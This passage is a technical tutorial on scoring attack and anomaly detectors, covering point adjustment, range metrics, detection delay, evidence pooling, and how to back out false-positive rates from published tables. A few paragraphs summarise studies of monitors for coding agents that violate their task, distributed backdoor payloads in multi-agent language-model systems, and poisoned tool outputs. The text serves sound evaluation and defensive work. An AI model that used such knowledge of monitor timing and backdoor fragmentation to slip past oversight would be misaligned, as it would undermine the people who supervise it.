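The simplest way to score a detector on a long attack is to count each observation separately, but long attacks then dominate the result. If one attack lasts 910 observations and nine others last 10 each, a detector that catches all of the long attack and none of the short ones has a recall of 0.91, despite missing nine of the ten attacks.

Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, proposed scoring each attack, or other anomaly, as a range. Recall for one range is

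recall = α × existence + (1 − α) × overlap

Existence is 1 if the detector flags any part of an attacked range and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the fraction of the range that the detector flags, with optional weights for position and a penalty for flagging it in several pieces. Recall for each range combines the two using a weight α, between 0 and 1, that the evaluator chooses. The evaluator then averages recall over all attacked ranges, so a short attack counts as much as a long one. Precision is computed similarly over the ranges that the detector flags, but without the existence term.

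Suppose an attack lasts 10 observations, a detector flags the first four, and α is 0.5. With equal weights, recall is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. With weights that fall steadily from the first observation to the last, it is 0.81, and with weights that rise steadily, it is 0.59. If the four flagged observations are instead split into two separate runs, a typical penalty halves the overlap term, and recall with equal weights is 0.60.

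Tatbul and colleagues recommend favouring early detection when a fast response matters, and late detection when the response is irreversible, as in firing a missile. Their scores reduce to ordinary precision and recall when every range is one observation long and the extra terms are switched off. This flexibility means two papers can report different values of "range-based recall" for the same alarms, so readers also need the settings.

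### Point adjustment and random alarms

A more generous convention, point adjustment, became standard in research on anomalies in time series after Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2018. If a detector flags at least one observation in an anomalous segment, the evaluator counts every observation in that segment as detected. The rationale is that one alarm is enough for an operator to investigate. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

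The trouble is that random alarms also hit long segments. Suppose 5% of observations belong to attacks that last 500 observations each, and a program flags 1% of all observations at random. The chance that it hits a given attack at least once is

1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993

After adjustment, its recall is therefore about 0.993, but its FPR is still 0.01 because the adjustment leaves clean observations unchanged. Its precision is 0.84 and its F1 is 0.91, compared with an F1 of 0.017 without adjustment. Lengthening the attacks from 10 observations to 500, with π fixed at 5%, raises the adjusted F1 from 0.15 to 0.91, even though the program has no skill.

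Kim, Choi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on five widely used data sets in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022). SWaT and WADI come from scaled-down water systems, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from server machines. They compared random scores with seven published detectors, using the threshold that gave each the best result.

| Data set | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Best published detector, adjusted F1 | Random scores, unadjusted F1 |
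|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 |

Random scores beat all seven detectors on four of the five data sets. In the exception, SMD, segments average only 90 observations, compared with hundreds or thousands in the other sets. The unadjusted scores in the last column are almost exactly what a program that flags everything would get, 2π/(1 + π), so they reflect only the attack share, π.

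Point adjustment also hides false alarms. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) gives an example in which a detector catches one long segment and raises two false alarms, yet has a precision of 0.8. If each alarm were counted once, precision would be 0.33.

### What evaluators use instead

Several replacements still credit the detector with a whole segment, but under stricter conditions. Kim and colleagues proposed crediting a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of it. On SWaT, their F1 averaged over all values of K was 0.88 for a trained detector and 0.41 for random scores. Another variant requires an alarm within the first k observations of a segment. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) notes that this makes random guessing much less effective, though precision can still be unreasonably high. For cases where any warning during an anomaly is enough, it recommends the composite F-score, which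 combines the fraction of anomalies detected with precision for single observations.

By 2026, the VUS-PR score had become the usual choice in this field. It extends the area under the precision-recall curve by adding a buffer on each side of every labelled anomaly and giving partial credit for flags inside the buffer. The evaluator averages the results over every buffer length up to a maximum, so the score doesn't depend on a single threshold or buffer length. TSB-AD, a large benchmark, reports nine scores, with VUS-PR as the main one, according to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026). Point-adjusted F1 is still among the nine, and *LEAP* (2026) reports it for comparability. *PaAno+* (2026) drops point adjustment from all of its scores.

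Buffers bring back some of the earlier score inflation. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that random scores averaged 0.03 on TSB-AD with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 observations. Their modified version chooses a buffer for each anomaly by comparing the detector's gain with that of random scores, which lowered the 0.16 to 0.04. Like average precision, VUS-PR also depends on the attack share.

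Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacement metrics on 250 time series by measuring how often random scores reached 90% of the best result from six real detectors. A single random attempt did so on 2% of the series under VUS-PR, 4% under VUS-ROC (the version based on the ROC curve) and 11% under affiliation F1 (which rewards flags close in time to an anomaly). When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts for each series, the figures rose to 8%, 60% and 98%. The replacements therefore work well if researchers report a single run, but some fail badly if researchers try many random seeds and publish the best. On another benchmark, the best of 41 attempts succeeded on 25% of the series even under VUS-PR.

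No single score covers everything an operator might want. In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) checked 37 scores against nine requirements, such as rewarding earlier alarms and fewer redundant ones, and found that none met all nine. They left out threshold-free scores such as VUS-PR.

Most benchmarks for language-model agents give a single verdict on each completed run, according to *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026). Among the studies that Abbasi and colleagues audited, however, DriftNet also reports an F1 for single steps, and LlamaFirewall reports recall for single prompts at an FPR of 1%.

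### Delay and false alarms per hour

Scoring each run as a whole counts an alarm at step 4 the same as one at the last step, and even credits an alarm that comes before the attack. Felicia and colleagues built *StepShield* to expose this, using synthetic sessions in which a coding agent starts to violate its task at a known step. They define the early intervention rate as the fraction of detected violations in which the first alarm comes at the violating step or within the next three steps.

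A monitor with 847 hand-written rules flagged 86% of the sessions that contained a violation. Its early intervention rate was 0.23, compared with 0.24 for random timing, and more than three quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. It therefore gave a timely alarm in about 20% of the violating sessions (0.86 × 0.23). There were only 108 violating sessions, but the gap between 86% and 20% is far too large to be sampling noise.

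Two detectors with nearly the same recall can also leave very different amounts of time to act. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies attacks that split a harmful payload into fragments, which come together only after the last step of a run. A detector trained on complete runs flagged 99.1% of unsafe runs, and its median first alarm came at step 8, six steps after the first fragment. Training it on partial runs moved the first alarm to the opening step, leaving a median of twelve steps to abort the run. This version caught 99.5% of attacks, with false alarms on 1% of clean runs.

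A delay means little without the false alarms that came with it, since a program that always raises an alarm has no delay at all. For a system that runs continuously, operators can plan around false alarms per hour:

false alarms per hour = FPR × clean units per hour

At 15 frames a second, a detector labels 54,000 frames an hour. If nearly all are clean, detector A's FPR of 0.05 means about 2,700 false alarms an hour. If A labels windows of 100 frames at the same FPR, it raises only 27 an hour, which is a manageable workload, while 2,700 is not. Evaluators also need to say whether a run of consecutive flagged frames counts as one alarm, as Wagner and colleagues define it, or as many.

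Average delay can mislead in two further ways. An alarm five steps too early and another five steps too late average out to a delay of zero, so premature alarms need to be counted separately. Attacks that never trigger an alarm have no delay to average, so a detector can look faster because it misses the attacks that take longest to find.

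## When more frequent attacks really are easier to detect

The fixed-rate formulas hold recall constant, but recall can rise with the attack density f when each unit contains many observations. How fast it rises depends on how the detector combines evidence from those observations.

### Averaging weak signals

Suppose a detector scores each observation and flags a window when the average of its n scores exceeds a threshold. Clean observations have scores with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and altering an observation adds δ to its score. If the scores vary independently, the average over a clean window has a standard deviation of σ/√n. A normally distributed quantity lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time, so a threshold of 1.645σ/√n gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

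When the attacker alters a fraction f of the observations, the average moves up by f·δ and its spread stays the same. The chance that it reaches the threshold is

recall = Φ(f·δ·√n/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With n = 100 and δ = σ, recall is 0.26 at f = 0.1, 0.64 at f = 0.2 and 0.91 at f = 0.3. If one window in ten is attacked, precision rises from 0.37 at the lowest of these densities to 0.67 at the highest. The attack share and the FPR are the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from better detection.

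Because the attack fraction f is multiplied by √n, halving f requires four times as many observations for the same recall. At f = 0.15, the detector needs 400 observations to reach a recall of 0.91. The f·δ term is the shift that Rani and Franceschetti proved to be proportional to f.

A longer window helps only if the attack continues at the same density. Ten altered observations in a window of 100 give a recall of 0.26, but the same ten in a window of 400 give 0.13, because the extra clean observations dilute them. The formula also overestimates recall for data such as video, where neighbouring frames resemble each other and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent frames.

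### Flagging a window after a single alarm

Many detectors label each observation separately, and the operator treats a window as attacked if any observation in it is flagged. With k altered observations among n, and independent errors,

recall = 1 − (1 − TPR)^k × (1 − FPR)^(n − k)

where TPR and FPR are the rates for single observations. Take a TPR of 0.3, an FPR of 0.001 and windows of 100. Recall is then 0.37 with one altered observation and 0.97 with ten. The rule also flags 9.5% of clean windows, whatever the attacker does elsewhere. Even the 0.37 is a little flattering. In about 7% of windows with one altered observation, the detector misses it and flags a clean one by mistake, which still counts as a detection.

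The jump from 0.37 to 0.97 depends on the detector having an independent chance of catching each alteration. Suppose instead that it always recognizes 30% of attackers' methods and never recognizes the rest, and that each attacker uses a single method. Ten alterations are no easier to catch than one, and recall stays at about 0.36. A tester who measures only the TPR for single observations can't tell these two cases apart, so testers have to measure recall for whole windows directly.

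Neither way of combining scores is always better. The table compares them in windows of 100 observations, with thresholds that give each a 5% false-alarm rate on clean windows. A weak alteration shifts an observation's score by σ, and a strong one by 3σ.

| Altered observations | Weak, average | Weak, any flag | Strong, average | Strong, any flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
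| 10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging works better against many weak alterations, and flagging on a single alarm works better against a few strong ones. A language-model agent that reads one poisoned tool output in a session is closer to the second case. But every attacked session in the AgentDrift collection has exactly one poisoned output, so the collection can't show how much recall would improve with more.

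### Testing whole batches

Some detectors pool evidence by comparing a batch of inputs with a reference set of clean ones. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse and colleagues (2017) used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples calculated from similarities between pairs of inputs. They then tested whether the distance was too large to be chance, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

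For most of the data sets and attacks in the study, 50 attacked inputs were enough for the test to raise an alarm in all 200 repetitions. The number needed depended on how much the attack changed the inputs. On images of handwritten digits, 10 inputs were enough for one attack that made large changes, while an attack that changed around 20 pixels required 100. The test couldn't reliably detect an attack that changed one pixel on average, even with 500 inputs. An alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which inputs were altered.

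These results show how recall grows with n, but not how it depends on f, because every batch was either entirely attacked or entirely clean. The results also depend on the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) repeated the experiment with a different attack algorithm on small colour photographs, and the test failed even with 10,000 images. This corresponds to a δ in the averaging formula so close to zero that no practical number of observations makes up for it.

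More recently, in *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of attacked photographs in batches of 50 and measured how often several tests raised an alarm. SAMMD is an earlier test based on the maximum mean discrepancy. VD compares how widely the two samples are spread in the classifier's internal features, and USAD combines VD with a measure of how those features react to random noise.

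| Attacked inputs in the batch | SAMMD | VD | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The false-alarm rate is close to 5% for all three tests, so the rise in each column is a real gain in detection. The table also shows why a single density is a poor basis for comparing tests. VD and USAD look identical when at least 60% of a batch is attacked, but at 20% VD catches more than twice as many batches as USAD, even though USAD is more elaborate and contains VD.

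Zhou and colleagues also derive the rule that halving the density requires about four times as many observations. They measure the number of observations by the effective sample size, nm/(n + m), where n is the number of reference inputs and m is the number of inputs under test. This never exceeds n, so testing more inputs eventually stops helping unless the reference set grows too.

The second experiment, which used a stronger attack and 100 reference inputs, fits the rule. When 10% of inputs were attacked, USAD's recall rose from 0.65 with batches of 50 to 0.96 with batches of 1,000. By the rule, reaching a recall of 0.65 with 5% attacked would take an effective sample size of about 133, which is impossible with only 100 reference inputs. The measured recall at 5% was 0.40 even with batches of 1,000. At 2% it was 0.11, not far above the false-alarm rate.

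A detector that pools evidence can also mistake an ordinary change in the data for a sparse attack. In the averaging example, altering 10% of observations by σ moves the average by 0.1σ. A harmless change that raises every clean score by 0.1σ moves the average by the same amount, so the detector would flag 26% of clean windows of 100 observations and 64% of windows of 400. Zhou and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. When clean photographs came from a slightly different collection, the two tests that make up USAD flagged 8% and 10% of the batches. Both tests still detected every fully attacked batch, and a stricter threshold removed most of the false alarms with little loss of detection. They didn't repeat this check with sparse attacks, which are much harder to distinguish from a harmless change.

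### A detector that scores whole episodes

The Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³) checks an agent's actions, rather than its observations, for signs of an attack. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) built it for agents that play Atari games, as described in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. An agent's consecutive actions follow fairly stable patterns, which an attack tends to disrupt.

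The detector first uses 12 clean episodes to build a table of how likely each action is to follow each other action. Its threshold is based on how far another 24 clean episodes stray from this table. When monitoring a new episode, the detector keeps updating a similar table for that episode and measures its distance from the original. It ignores the first steps, when the new table contains too few actions to be reliable, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold over a set window of steps.

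The tests covered five attacks on three types of agent in each of three games. In Pong, precision and recall were perfect in all 15 combinations. In Freeway, they were perfect in 12, and recall in the other three was 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Tekgul and colleagues found that in the combinations with low recall, the attack changed few of the agent's actions, as few as 20% to 30% in some Freeway episodes.

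The averaging formula predicts this effect, but the relevant density here is the fraction of actions changed. The attacks continued throughout each episode, and many altered frames didn't change the agent's choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when an attacker alters fewer frames. Tekgul and colleagues expect less frequent attacks to be harder for AD³ to detect and less damaging, but they didn't test this. The evidence is also fairly limited, because each figure comes from ten episodes and the researchers chose the detector's settings for each game and agent to maximize F1.

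In Breakout, the main problem was low precision. For one type of agent, the detector had perfect recall but a precision of 0.7 against four of the five attacks. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and clean episodes, the detector flagged about 43% of the clean ones. Attacked agents lose at Breakout quickly, in as few as 112 steps, so the detector has to judge an episode early. The best settings ignored only the first 60 steps, compared with 400 in Pong, and even a clean episode can look abnormal that early. In the averaging formula, a damaging attack increases f·δ but also reduces n, because it ends the episode before much evidence has accumulated.

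### Clean observations after an attack

An attack can also raise a detector's false-positive rate. An altered observation may push the protected system into situations it rarely encounters, so the clean observations that follow look abnormal. If the detector labels whole episodes, these abnormal observations help it, because one alteration leaves several pieces of evidence.

If the detector labels single observations and the evaluator counts those that follow an altered one as clean, the FPR depends on how often the attacker alters observations. Suppose each alteration disturbs the next ten observations, alterations are well spaced, and the detector flags 10% of disturbed observations but 0.1% of other clean ones. When 0.1% of observations are altered, about 1% of the clean ones are disturbed, and the overall FPR is 0.002. When 1% are altered, about 10% of the clean ones are disturbed, and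 the overall FPR is 0.011. With a TPR of 0.3, precision rises only from 0.13 to 0.22. The fixed-rate formula, with an FPR of 0.001 measured on entirely clean episodes, would give a rise from 0.23 to 0.75.

Majadas, García and Fernández (2024), in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, give an example of an attack that moves an agent off course. Their detector groups transitions (state, action, next state and reward) from clean episodes into clusters, then flags any new transition that is too far from the centre of the nearest cluster. It worked particularly well against an attacker that planned for long-term damage. The researchers attribute this to the agent passing through rarely visited states, where transitions differ more from those the detector learned from. They don't separate altered transitions from later clean ones, so the size of the carry-over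 effect is unknown.

### Rare attacks may be different attacks

Recall depends on δ as well as density. So far δ has been constant, but an attacker who strikes rarely will probably choose different moments from one who strikes often, as in the strategically-timed attack. If the alterations at those moments shift the score by 3σ instead of σ, the averaging detector catches as many windows at f = 0.1 as it would at f = 0.3 with the weaker shift. Choosing the moment could instead make the alterations less conspicuous.

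Majadas and colleagues found that alterations were sometimes harder and sometimes easier to detect when the attacker attacked at every step. In a task that involved driving an underpowered car up a hill, their detector caught 61% of the alterations under attacks at every step and 80% when the attacker weighed damage against the number of attacks. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, it caught 80% under attacks at every step and 69% under strategically-timed attacks.

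These percentages are hard to interpret without the matching false-positive rates. The detector's threshold for each cluster was the average distance of the cluster's training transitions from its centre, so some clean transitions, possibly many, must lie beyond it. In acrobot, a task with a simulated two-jointed arm, the detector caught every strategically timed alteration, but the researchers describe its ROC results for that attack as relatively poor, which suggests that the threshold also flagged many clean transitions. The experiments show that timing can affect detection, but they don't show whether attackers who strike less often are generally easier or harder to catch.

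### What happens in medicine and with human reviewers

Medical researchers have studied for decades whether a test's error rates change with prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. Textbooks often treat sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the FPR) as fixed properties of a test.

In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) examined 23 published meta-analyses, each combining several studies of a test. In eight of them, prevalence was statistically significantly associated with sensitivity or specificity. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

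A much larger analysis, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023), found that sensitivity was higher and specificity lower when disease was more common. It used 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses and compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence group, the odds of correctly identifying a sick person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy one were 0.47 times as high. At these ratios, a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10 at low prevalence would have a sensitivity of about 0.85 and an FPR of about 0.19 at high prevalence.

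The usual explanation is that the patients differ, which doctors call the spectrum effect. A specialist clinic sees more sick people than a family doctor does, and they tend to be more seriously ill, which makes their disease easier to detect. The clinic's healthy patients were often referred because they had suspicious symptoms, so disease is harder to rule out in them. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models this by moving the average of a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, while the cut-off for disease stays fixed. In the model, sensitivity and specificity vary by 30%, and the ratio TPR/FPR changes tenfold. The ratio rises as the disease becomes rarer, so precision falls less than the fixed-rate formula predicts.

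Murad and colleagues caution that other differences between studies, including imperfect reference tests and different thresholds, may have contributed. They also excluded studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately, because prevalence in such studies is artificial. Most tests of attack detectors resemble the excluded studies. Varying the mix in such a test changes only the share of inputs that are attacked, but a detector moved to a setting with more attacks may also receive different kinds of attacks and clean inputs.

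Human reviewers add another reason for the rates to change. People searching for targets, such as weapons in X-ray images of luggage, miss a larger fraction of them when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Much of the effect comes from searchers becoming more willing to conclude that nothing is there, which also reduces their false alarms. A reviewer might act like the invented detector A (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05) in a test with many attacks and like B (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.005) in a job where attacks are rare. If people review alarms before anyone acts on them, a test in which half the cases are attacks may therefore overstate the recall of the whole system, even if the software works the same in both settings.

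### Measuring damage beside recall

A recall of 0.26 at low density may be a serious weakness or hardly matter, depending on what the missed attacks do. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs an agent a percentage of its reward equal to the percentage of observations altered, and that an alarm prevents the whole loss. For the averaging detector with n = 100 and δ = σ, the results are:

| Density f | Recall | Loss without a detector | Average loss with the detector |
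|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 5% | 4.4% |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 10% | 7.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.44 | 15% | 8.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 20% | 7.2% |
| 0.30 | 0.91 | 30% | 2.6% |

Recall is worst at the lowest density, but average loss peaks in the middle of the range, where attacks are frequent enough to do damage and still often escape detection. A test at f = 0.3 alone would miss this. The position of the peak depends on how damage grows with density, and that growth is rarely linear. Strategically-timed attacks did their full damage at a density of 25%, and a single poisoned output can be enough against a language-model agent. Evaluators therefore have to measure damage at each density and plot it beside recall and the false-positive rate.

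In one of the Freeway combinations where AD³ had low recall, the agent's average score remained high under attack. The episodes that the detector missed therefore did limited harm, and recall alone makes the failure look worse than it was.

Damage figures can also mislead if they ignore false alarms. In Pong, Tekgul and colleagues ended the game when the detector raised an alarm, and counted how often the agent lost. Without a defence, the agent lost all ten games under each of the five attacks, and with AD³ it lost none. A program that stopped every game immediately would also have a losing rate of zero, but AD³'s perfect precision in Pong makes its result convincing.

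The same problem is harder to dismiss in a study of simulated self-driving cars. *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, plots crash rates with and without a detector as attacks grow stronger. The detector, which classifies each time step separately, prevented the crashes the attacks would have caused, but its threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of clean steps. A drive in the simulator lasts up to 40 steps. If the detector checked every step and its errors were independent, it would stop 1 − 0.9^40 = 98.5% of clean 40-step drives. Real errors are probably correlated, which would lower the figure, but the crash rate under attack doesn't measure how many clean drives the detector would interrupt.

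## Reading a published result: the recommender-system study

Cao and colleagues reported in 2020 that a detector for attacks on a shopping recommender does better when attacks are more frequent. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) added more results. Precision, recall and F1 all rise with attack frequency, but neither paper gives a false-positive rate (FPR) or the attack share of the test set. A reader can recover much of this missing information from the published scores.

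### What the researchers attacked and tested

The target was a recommender that Xian, Fu and colleagues built from Amazon reviews and product data (*Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, 2019). Users, products, brands, categories and words from reviews form a network, joined by links such as "purchased" and "produced by". An agent starts at a user and follows links to a product it can recommend, for example from the user to a past purchase, then to its brand, then to another product of that brand. The agent learns by reinforcement, trying many paths and getting a higher reward when the final product suits the user better. A path has at most three links and four points.

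The attacker alters the lists of numbers that represent the user and the agent's position in the network. In the l1 attack, which was used for the frequency results, the attacker changes only the number that most affects the agent's training loss. On Amazon's Beauty data, this attack cut the recommender's NDCG, a score for how well it ranks products, from 4.654 to 2.695, a drop of 42%. Wang and colleagues list the same attacked score beside a clean score of 5.449, which makes the drop 51%. Xian and colleagues had published the higher clean score for the original system, so it probably comes from a different run than the attacked score.

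The detector works on the path the agent chose and doesn't use the altered numbers. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, encodes the path. A classifier then gives more weight to some steps than to others and outputs the probability of an attack. The detection unit is therefore one path. Cao and colleagues trained the detector on one kind of attack, the l1 attack at strength 0.1, and tested it on several. The 2022 paper names this as the training attack in one place but names a different attack in another.

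The researchers changed the rule of the strategically-timed attack to make it attack less often. Their version compares the probabilities of the agent's two most probable actions and attacks when the gap exceeds a cut-off, so it picks the steps where the agent is most confident. Both papers define attack frequency as a fraction of time steps, which would make it a density. But when the researchers discuss the results, they describe a frequency of 0.118 as 11.8% of examples, which sounds like an attack share.

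### Recovering the false-positive rate

The formula for precision links four quantities, so any three of them determine the fourth. With P for precision, solving for the FPR gives

FPR = TPR·π·(1 − P) / (P·(1 − π))

Neither paper includes this calculation. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the published precision and recall on the Beauty data, one on the assumption that half of the test paths were attacked and the other on the assumption that the share attacked equaled the stated frequency.

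| Stated frequency | Precision | Recall | FPR if π = 0.5 | FPR if π = frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.579 | 0.921 | 0.912 | 0.078 | 0.108 |
| 0.451 | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| 0.316 | 0.918 | 0.879 | 0.079 | 0.036 |
| 0.279 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| 0.118 | 0.837 | 0.401 | 0.078 | 0.010 |

If half the paths were attacked, an FPR of 0.078 fits all five rows within rounding. If the frequency was instead the share of paths attacked, the FPR would have to fall from 0.108 to 0.010 as attacks became rarer, but the FPR of a fixed detector tested on the same clean paths wouldn't change. Frequent attacks can raise the FPR by disturbing the clean inputs that follow them, but here the increase would have to cancel the change in attack share almost exactly in every row, which is very unlikely.

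The constant FPR shows that the attack share stayed the same, but not that it was one half. The FPR would also be constant if a third of the paths were attacked in every row, at 0.039, or if two thirds were, at 0.156. The evidence for one half is that Cao and colleagues sampled 100,000 paths at random from each file of agent actions, so a test that combines one attacked file with the clean file would be balanced. They don't describe how they combined the files, but this is the most natural reading.

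In a balanced test, precision equals recall/(recall + FPR). With the FPR fixed at 0.078, precision falls from 0.921 to 0.837 only because recall falls from 0.912 to 0.401. The detector raises about 7,800 false alarms per 100,000 clean paths in every row, but it catches far fewer attacked paths at the lowest frequency. If only 11.8% of the test paths had been attacked, precision in the bottom row would have been about 0.41.

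The table is therefore consistent with a balanced test in which only recall changed. F1 rises from 0.543 at the lowest frequency to 0.917 at the highest, and none of that rise comes from a change in the share of inputs that were attacked.

### Checking the other rows

The Beauty results have 16 rows, covering different kinds, strengths and frequencies of attack. If half the test inputs are attacked, the FPR is about 0.078 in 15 of the rows. These include the row for an attack called l2, of which the detector catches only 11.9%. The exception is the counterfactual attack, which Wang and colleagues added in 2022 and which replaces parts of one state with parts of another. Its FPR is 0.099, possibly because the researchers used a new sample of clean paths or retrained the detector.

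The implied FPR is about 0.085 on the Clothing data, close to the Beauty figure, but about 0.194 in all four Cellphones rows. On Cellphones, the detector apparently flags almost one clean path in five, even though its F1 reaches 0.817. Precision, recall and F1 don't show this weakness directly.

A second block of Beauty results also has the heading "Frequency":

| Value under "Frequency" | Precision | Recall |
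|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.823 | 0.362 |
| 0.04 | 0.906 | 0.754 |
| 0.06 | 0.915 | 0.841 |
| 0.08 | 0.918 | 0.872 |
| 0.3 | 0.922 | 0.927 |

These values are probably attack strengths. If they were frequencies, recall would climb to 0.872 at 0.08, drop to 0.401 at 0.118 and then climb again. The published recall of 0.362 in the first row would also be too high. An attacker who alters 2% of the steps in four-step paths can reach at most 8% of the paths. Even if the detector caught all of those and flagged untouched paths at its usual rate of 0.078, recall would be only 0.15. The values fit well as strengths, since the ordinary l1 attack at strength 0.1 has a recall of 0.890, between those for 0.08 and 0.3.

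### Why recall might have fallen

Pooling of evidence could explain some of the lost recall, since a path with one altered step gives the detector less evidence than a path with three. The labels could also explain some of it. If the researchers labelled every path from an attacked file as attacked, some of those paths may contain no altered step. The detector is unlikely to flag these paths, and each one it doesn't flag counts as a miss.

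We can test this explanation by assuming that the attacker alters each step independently with probability f. A four-step path then contains at least one altered step with probability 1 − (1 − f)^4. We also assume that the detector flags 93% of altered paths, which is about the highest recall in the Beauty results, and 7.8% of untouched ones. The table includes a three-step version as well, because the first point of every path is the user and the agent may therefore make only three decisions per path.

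| Frequency f | Predicted recall, four steps | Predicted recall, three steps | Published recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.579 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.912 |
| 0.451 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.908 |
| 0.316 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.879 |
| 0.279 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.829 |
| 0.118 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.401 |

The four-step version comes close to the published recall of 0.401 at the lowest frequency. It predicts far too many misses in the middle rows, and the three-step version is worse. Untouched paths could account for the recall of 0.879 at a frequency of 0.316 only if about 94% of the paths had an altered step. If attacks were timed independently at each step, 78% would have one.

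The actual timing of the alterations wasn't independent, because the rule picks the steps where the agent is most confident. If the agent tends to be most confident at the same point in every path, the alterations will be spread more evenly across paths, and fewer paths will have none. Unaltered paths may explain part of the loss, but the papers don't report how many there were.

The strength of the attack in this series is also uncertain. At a frequency of 0.579, recall is 0.912, higher than the 0.890 for the ordinary l1 attack at strength 0.1. Either the series used a stronger attack, or alterations at confident steps are easier to detect. Since a lower frequency also means a stricter choice of steps, the experiment can't separate the effect of attacking less often from that of attacking at different steps.

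The scores here also depend on how the paths are labelled. In the four-step version at a frequency of 0.118, about 61% of the paths labelled as attacked were not attacked. Relabelling them as clean would raise recall from 0.41 to 0.93 and lower precision from 0.84 to about 0.75.

### Steps for reading other tables

1. Find the detection unit and work out what the varied number measures. It may be the attack share, the density or the strength of each alteration. The description of how the researchers built the test set is a better guide than a column heading.

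2. Solve for the missing quantity. Precision, recall and the attack share give the FPR. If a paper reports accuracy, recall and the FPR but not the attack share, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, rearrange the accuracy formula to find it:

   π = (accuracy − (1 − FPR)) / (TPR − (1 − FPR))

We can try this on a table from *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests detectors of product texts that sellers have doctored to fool recommenders based on language models. On Amazon data, the paper's own detector has an accuracy of 0.93, a recall of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.03. Together, these figures imply an attack share of 0.44.

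3. Allow for rounding before trusting the answer. Baygin and colleagues treat each published figure as a range of half a unit in its last decimal place. For GuardAgent, this widens the answer to anything from 0.33 to 0.56. A much worse detector in the same table, with an accuracy of 0.51, a recall of 0.02 and an FPR of 0.01, narrows it to between 0.48 and 0.51, so the test was probably balanced. The bad detector is more informative because its success rates on attacked and clean inputs are so far apart. When the two rates are nearly equal, accuracy reveals almost nothing about the attack share.

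4. Compare the implied FPR across rows. It should stay constant if the detector, threshold, clean data and attack share are the same. If it doesn't, at least one of them has probably changed, or the assumed attack share is wrong.

5. If the class sizes are known, check whether any whole-number counts could produce the scores. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, provide free software, mlscorecheck, that searches for such counts and takes rounding into account. If none exist, either the scores or the assumed description of the test must be wrong. Scores averaged over several test sets can fail the check for a single set without containing any mistake, so the reader has to know how the researchers combined them.

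Published results fail this check often enough to make it worthwhile. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,456 published results on predicting software defects. It found that 262 (11%) were inconsistent and another 29% gave too little information to check.

6. If recall still changes after these checks, look for what else changed with the attack frequency. The strength and timing of the alterations may have changed, and so may the fraction of "attacked" units that contain no alteration.

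## Restating a test result for the attack rate in use

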